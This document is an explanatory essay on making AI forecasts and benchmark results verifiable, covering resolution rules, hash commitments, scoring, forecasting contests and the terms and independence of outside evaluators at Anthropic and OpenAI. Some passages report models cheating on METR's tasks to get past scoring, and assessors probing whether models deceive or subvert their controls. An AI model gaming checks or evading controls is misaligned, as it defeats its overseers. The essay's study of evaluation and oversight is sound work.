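Someone forecasting AI progress can choose the measure of success and the list of cases in advance, as researchers do in a registered trial. This adds only a few lines of text. Each forecast needs exact wording, a probability, a deadline and a timestamp the forecaster can't alter. It also needs a source for checking the outcome, a named person to judge it, and a rule for unclear cases. The forecaster must then publish every entry, including the failures.

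### What goes into an entry

Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, a question on a public forecasting website, specifies the leaderboard column that decides the answer and the date when forecasting stops. Under its rules, the closing date moves if the organisers postpone the contest, and the model with the lower cost per task wins a tie. A disqualified model's score doesn't count, unless the only reason for disqualification was a refusal to meet the licensing terms for winners.

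Even neutral judges disagree about whether a vaguely worded forecast came true. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reviews 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A panel of eight experts had judged about 45% of them accurate. The experts agreed most on plain statements, such as one about satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and least on ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

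Muehlhauser had to infer how confident Kahn and Wiener were in the 100 forecasts because they hadn't recorded a probability for each one. They had described a separate list of "less likely" developments as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which puts the upper limit at odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. They must have thought the 100 forecasts were more likely than that. If Kahn and Wiener had given each forecast 85%, their Brier score would have been about 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

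The date on a forecast is only useful if the forecaster can't change the entry afterwards. Forecasting websites store each forecast with its time, and an email to several people works nearly as well. Forecasters can still update a forecast by adding a new dated entry, but they should say in advance which entry will count, such as the last one made at least a month before the deadline.

The person who resolves a question should not have made a forecast on it. Some questions will have to be voided, perhaps because a data source disappears, and these should stay on the list with the reason. Otherwise, people could hide wrong forecasts by voiding the questions. If the entries are numbered, readers can see when one is missing.

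An outsider's record can follow most of these rules and still mislead. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a grading rule, archived sources and a dated history of changes for each prediction. But it picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its score of one hit in five settled forecasts is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. It also set some of its grading rules too late. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that within five years "deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The ledger opened its entry in June 2026 and graded the forecast by whether AI had displaced radiologists. It recorded a miss because the number of radiologists had grown, but a machine could read scans better than radiologists without putting any of them out of work.

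### Sealing a forecast with a cryptographic commitment

Forecasters who want to keep a prediction secret for now, for instance because it reveals a company's plans, can use a cryptographic commitment to prove later what they predicted. They run the text of the forecast through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 64-character code, and publish only the code. When they later publish the text, anyone can run the same function on it and check whether it gives the same code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to recover an unguessable text from its code, or to find two texts that share one.

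A short forecast is easy to guess from its hash. Someone who suspects that the hidden text is a known sentence followed by a whole-number percentage can hash all 101 versions and see which one matches. The forecaster should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and reveal the string along with the forecast. The hash also contains no date, so the forecaster has to publish it somewhere that lets other people check when it appeared.

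A commitment proves what one text contained, but not how many other texts the forecaster committed to. Ten yes-or-no events have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. A forecaster could publish a code for each combination under different names and later reveal only the correct forecast, which would pass every check and appear to show that the forecaster had predicted all ten events.

The solution is a public list with one code per question, all under one name, and a date by which the forecaster must open every one. The penalty for leaving a code sealed matters too. Suppose the forecaster who gave ten events an 80% chance opens the six hits and leaves the four misses sealed:

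| Treatment of a sealed forecast | Brier score with four misses sealed |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.04 |
| Score it as a 50% forecast | 0.12 |
| Give it the worst possible penalty, 1 | 0.42 |

Opening all ten gives 0.28, so only the harshest rule makes it worthwhile to reveal the misses.

### Rewriting "AI will write 90% of the code"

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* contains the exact wording of Amodei's disputed forecast that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He didn't name a source that could settle whether the forecast came true.

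The choice of source can decide the answer. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports a survey of 7,258 web developers, who said that AI generated 56% of their code on average, up from 28% in the 2025 survey. By that measure the forecast was still far from true in 2026, whatever was happening at Anthropic. A version that two strangers should resolve alike might read:

| Part of the record | Entry |
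|---|---|
| Question | Will AI have written at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic's staff merge into the company's shared projects from 1 to 30 September 2025? |
| What counts | Lines added by the merge. A line is AI-written if the logs show that a model produced it and no person changed it before the merge. Copied libraries and scripts that nobody merged don't count. |
| Source | A count from Anthropic's logs, published with the program that produced it by 31 December 2025 |
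| Probability | 65% |
| Date of forecast | March 2025, on a public forecasting website |
| Resolver | A named person outside Anthropic who has made no forecast on the question |
| Unclear cases | If the count is a range, use the midpoint. If Anthropic publishes no count, the answer is no. The resolver decides anything else and publishes the reasons. |

Amodei gave no probability, so the 65% is Greenblatt's interpretation of his view. If the answer was no, the forecast adds 0.42 to the total Brier penalty.

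The rule treats a missing count as a miss because Amodei's company, Anthropic, holds the logs. If a missing count voided the question, he could avoid a miss by publishing nothing. Voiding would be fairer for an outside forecaster, who can't make Anthropic publish anything.

Before anyone forecasts, the author can give the draft rules to two people and ask each to classify some invented cases separately. For example, a programmer might accept a function from a model and then rename a variable on every line, or a model might translate an old program into a new language. Under these rules, the first case counts as human work and the second as AI work. If the two readers disagree, the wording needs revision.

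This question is precise, but it covers only one company, and many of Amodei's listeners cared about programming in general. A second question could be whether the average in the next developer survey will reach 90%. That would be easy to settle, but it would measure what developers believe, and it would give someone who writes ten lines a day the same weight as someone who writes a thousand.

### Platforms and the questions that fail

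Public platforms handle much of this work, but some of their questions still have to be thrown out. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, and an expert checked 100 of them. Three had to be annulled, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the sources they named did not publish the figures needed.

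This sample gives an estimated failure rate of 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). The interval includes Metaculus's 8% rate, so the sample doesn't show that the agents write better questions than people do. The agents' questions also had less than three months in which to fail.

AI agents also resolved the questions. Among the 100 that the expert checked, they answered two incorrectly and failed to annul two others. The agents built on Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none of the 1,499, partly because they relied on search-result snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question, so the full set would take about 325 hours. A sensible compromise is to have software resolve every question and a person check a random sample.

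Automation also makes it tempting to choose questions because they are easy to settle. A program can produce thousands of questions about next month's share prices and look up the answers, but Bosse and colleagues warn that such questions are often trivial or closely related. A hundred forecasts that all depend on whether the stock market falls are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

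### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* recorded people's predictions for the year before the outcomes were known. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. On several questions they could also give an 80% range, which should contain the true value 80% of the time. Epoch AI published the results:

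| Question | Figure given at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
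| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, which is close to the ideal. But all the forecasters predicted the same seven outcomes, so one surprise, such as the growth in revenue, could make most of them wrong at once. They did well on benchmarks and worse on financial questions and public opinion.

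The survey also had problems that careful wording might have prevented. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. Forecasters also started from a revenue figure that included an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling this total would have given $19.2 billion, still well short of the result, so the outdated number explains only part of the error.

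The survey's starting figure for FrontierMath rose to about 25% after the release of o3. That figure came from OpenAI's own test, but the result was based on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year, so the final score came from a different test than the one people had forecast. After Epoch AI published its analysis, the recorded OSWorld result also rose from 66.3% to 72.6%, doubling the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The 86% in the table may still reflect the earlier result.

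Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided the outcomes of the forecasting questions and chose the scoring method. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. Three of his colleagues appeared there, in 10th, 16th and 41st place out of 413. Most of the results came from publicly available numbers that left him little discretion, but a resolver from another organisation would have removed the doubt about his impartiality.

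Participants chose whether to show their names, so forecasters who advertise a high rank are a self-selected group, though the medians include everyone who answered.

Record-keepers can also misreport what people predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel. One question asked people to predict how others would judge an outcome, but the institute had presented their answers as probabilities of the outcome itself. A reader could find the mistake because the question's wording was available.

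### Live forecasting tests for models

ForecastBench, which the same institute runs, asks models about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI explains that the system collects new questions and outcomes every night. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the rest from databases of things like share prices. The scores are Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty and converted to a scale where higher is better:

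Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On ForecastBench's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. *The copier line*, an analysis of the published data, notes that a model must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard and that missing answers are treated as 50%. Treating missing answers this way would be too lenient for sealed forecasts, but it is safer here because models have to answer before anyone knows the outcome.

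By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries. The system's overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and it ranked above them on the market questions, which no AI system had done before.

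This comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the models have answered different ones since, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* puts the superforecasters' index on market questions at 80.3 in April 2026, 4.5 points ahead of the best AI system. *The copier line* puts it at 75.6 in August, although the superforecasters had made no new forecasts. Newly settled questions or a change in the difficulty adjustment could explain the fall. The models' scores may have moved for the same reasons, so the new ranking could still be right, but it depends heavily on the adjustment. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

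Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in finding fault with ForecastBench. But one of its criticisms rests on an admission by ForecastBench's own team that GPT-4.5, when given market prices along with the questions, gave exactly the market's number for 26 of 122. A model that copies good forecasts can score well even if it can't forecast.

Metaculus avoids the adjustment by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot in the 2026 results. ForecastBench and Metaculus therefore both show that the best AI systems now forecast about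 as well as very good human forecasters, at least on the kinds of questions these tests use.

Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is less clear how well AI systems handle conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions are also much harder to score, because only one election result can happen.

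### Fixing a model test in advance

A benchmark score needs the same kind of record as a forecast. Before the first run, the tester should write down the benchmark version, the harness, the limits on time and computing, and the number of attempts. The tester should also state whether the score will be the average or the best result, and how to treat runs that crash or in which the model cheats. METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol came from three ways of treating cheating. Afterwards, the tester should publish every run, including those that failed for technical reasons.

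*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that follows much of this advice. Every model was given the same 68 mathematics problems, all still unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so there were no unclear answers to grade. According to Epoch AI, each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. A second attempt might have solved others, but allowing only one stops anyone from trying repeatedly and reporting the best run.

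These 68 problems were originally unsolved, so no one could leak the answers. Now 17 of them have solutions, which later models may be trained on. Epoch AI therefore lists the date of each solution so that readers can compare it with a model's training cutoff.

Test answers tend to leak. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4 could fill in hidden answers from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, 57% of the time, well above chance. A held-out test set prevents this by keeping the questions from developers, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. The paper proposes that testers publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance, then reveal a random sample for others to inspect, and replace some of the questions after each round.

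Secret test questions can still be chosen unfairly. Wohnig and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, includes only questions that five particular models had failed. A new model of equal ability would score higher than those five only because nobody had used its failures to choose the questions.

A test set can also be secret from everyone except one competitor. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has access to the questions and solutions for all but 50. Comparing a model's scores on those 50 and on the rest could reveal only a large unfair advantage, because the score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 7 percentage points for a model that solves half of them.

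### Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath also shows that a private test can contain serious errors for a long time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the details of the correction on 12 June 2026:

| | Main set (Tiers 1–3) | Hardest problems (Tier 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the correction | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |
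| Problems remaining | 295 | 43 |

If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version of FrontierMath. The true limit was probably higher, since some errors may not have affected the answer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors therefore distorted claims about how much mathematics AI could do more than they distorted comparisons between models.

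The random inspection that Wohnig and colleagues propose would probably have revealed that FrontierMath contained errors. If 42% of the problems have errors, the chance that ten picked at random are all sound is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. But the inspectors would have needed enough expertise to spot the errors, and a single FrontierMath problem can take a specialist hours or days.

Epoch AI dated the correction, counted the changes in each set and kept the old version available. This matters for forecasts that people have already settled. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score on the old version was 40.7%. Rescoring the same models on the corrected problems would probably raise that score and make the forecast look too low, but the forecasters were predicting scores on the version that existed at the time. Their record should keep the original result, with a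 note about the errors in the old version.

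## Outside evaluators of AI developers: access, independence and effect

Anyone can run a benchmark on a released model under rules fixed in advance. But outsiders need the company's permission to find out how it trained the model or what its unreleased models can do. For years, AI developers have let outside organisations test some models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

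### The September pledges

Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic on 12 September, in an essay that called for slower AI development. He wrote that every leading developer should give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

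Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants evaluators, a power that banks do not have over their regulators.

A week later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment supports that view, since factory auditors there became far more truthful under reforms that included payment from a central pool.

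METR doesn't take money from Anthropic. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

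Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When the chair of a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined in a letter to supply the full report because it could help other AI developers (White, 2026). The letter accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

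Anthropic did not write METR's conclusions, so in a narrow sense it had no editorial control over them. A reader who doubts them has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR isn't selling the models, but it is much less useful than being able to check the figures.

Earlier terms for outside evaluators were stricter. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, though it didn't do so and redacted nothing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required outside testers to get written approval before publishing. Testers could use their own results for non-commercial research, but anything they produced with an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ended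 after two years, except for trade secrets.

### What OpenAI's four assessors may see and publish

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out terms for two of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms for the other two.

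| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; may publish nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; needs confirmation of what staff say before publishing it |
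| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish some findings |

Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and to the raw reasoning those models write before they answer. They can also read selected internal tests and a large number of past transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI approves each staff member and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce takes no compensation beyond computing, equipment and workspace. It can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety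 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, a gap in the logs would count as such evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff reveal.

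NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter employees with complaints. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

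OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

These agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be keeping a weaker promise, made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI could still fulfil the pledge. Until then, because Altman did not list what the access would include, "employee-like" is as hard to grade as Ray Kurzweil's "commonly used".

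### Ties between evaluators and developers

Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. It named OpenAI as the funder only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score, so until then readers could not take the funding into account. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the next month that the contract had ruled out earlier disclosure and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Despite the funding, Epoch AI later published a score for the released o3 that was far below the one OpenAI had announced.

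The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that covers such ties. It requires that the company have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares. Evaluators also state in a checklist whether anyone on the evaluation currently works for the company or a direct competitor. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI.

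*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has many loopholes. The employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses people who have just left the company, finished consulting for it or received an offer from it. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's examples include a researcher who consulted for OpenAI, is listed as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the model.

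In another example, someone who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet the checklist was correct that nobody worked for both METR and Anthropic. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own published disclosures, so the problem was more a gap in the checklist than a lack of candour. Disclosing the talks also doesn't remove the person's reason to please a prospective employer. Some medical bodies go beyond disclosure and let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not the vote.

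AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would allow it to continue the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

Many evaluators also depend on the same donors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He expects some to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their views. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, because the public has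 to be able to trust the result. He cites METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

Social ties are harder to list on a form. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR would probably have to step aside altogether if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors. A strict rule of this kind would also exclude many of the people who understand the models best, since a large share of them learned the work at AI companies.

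Fear of losing access is the hardest of these problems to fix with a rule. An evaluator that depends on the company for future access has a reason to soften its report, even if it takes no money. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) offers some reassurance. It concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to support its claim of very low risk, although METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence.

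The dispute concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic had asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five people chose a higher answer. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the claim was inaccurate. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with people who gave the less reassuring answers can only reduce the number of such answers.

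METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement, and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption. In November, METR disagreed with the company again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. These reviews show that METR is willing to contradict a company it depends on for access, but they can't show that the dependence has no effect, because nobody can see what METR would have written with guaranteed access.

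### What companies did about 179 serious findings

A critical finding is of little use if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, was published by the Belfer Center in November 2026 and draws on 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports dated from March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about a possible safety hazard in an identifiable company's models, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response on the public record.

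A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that read a report, fixed the fault and said nothing would count as not responding. It might keep quiet because describing the fix would help people attack other models with the same weakness. It might also have known about the fault before the report appeared, or have been about to replace the model. The 25 documented responses are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often companies act.

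If a company doesn't say how it responded to an evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed a fault or ignored it. Companies can often say more, as OpenAI did after outside reviewers recommended changes to how it tested its open-weight gpt-oss models for misuse. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. Evaluators could also repeat a failed test on the company's next model, adding some new questions in case the company had fixed only the published examples. This would show whether the fault remained, but not whether the evaluators' report had prompted any repair.

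Governments seldom acted on the findings either. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### How an evaluator's rules change the result

METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. If time horizons double every four months, this roughly 25-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR had no commercial reason to prefer either number.

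How to count cheating depends on what a reader wants to know. Counting it as failure measures how often the model does the task as intended, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets past the scoring program, which matters to someone worried about models that evade checks. Leaving out every run in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, but this assumes that the model would have done as well on those runs as on the rest. If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, 71 hours is too high.

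METR's assessment of Anthropic had a similar problem. METR estimated that capability scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Two years of progress at the earlier pace would take under 13 months at the first rate and about 17 at the second. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR published the alternative estimates, so readers could see how much the answer depended on the method, but they could not redo the analysis with the redacted evidence.

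### What the law requires

Developers grant nearly all of this access voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by testing them against simulated attacks, but developers may do this themselves. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act goes further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025. It commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty in their own assessment.

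California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require it to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, takes a similar approach. Neither law gives evaluators the right to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI, so either company could end its present arrangements with them without violating either law.

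### Delay, secrecy and scarce expertise

METR's warning about Anthropic's mid-July models appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. Anthropic may have heard the concern sooner in private, but customers and governments did not. The review of the February report took from early March to late April and did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. Giving companies time to respond adds to the delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible when attackers could exploit a flaw the same day, but harder to justify when the finding is that a company's public claim was wrong.

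Giving outside evaluators access also means that a company's secrets can be stolen from them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. After incidents involving Anthropic's models in outside testers' systems, the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). These conditions are reasonable, but a small evaluator will find them harder to meet than a firm of Accenture's size.

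Few organisations can do this work. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the tests, because few groups outside the major developers had the necessary infrastructure and expertise. METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about two leading developers. The planned $2 billion from Anthropic and Accenture should fund training for more evaluators, but many of them will have been trained with money from a company they may later have to criticise.
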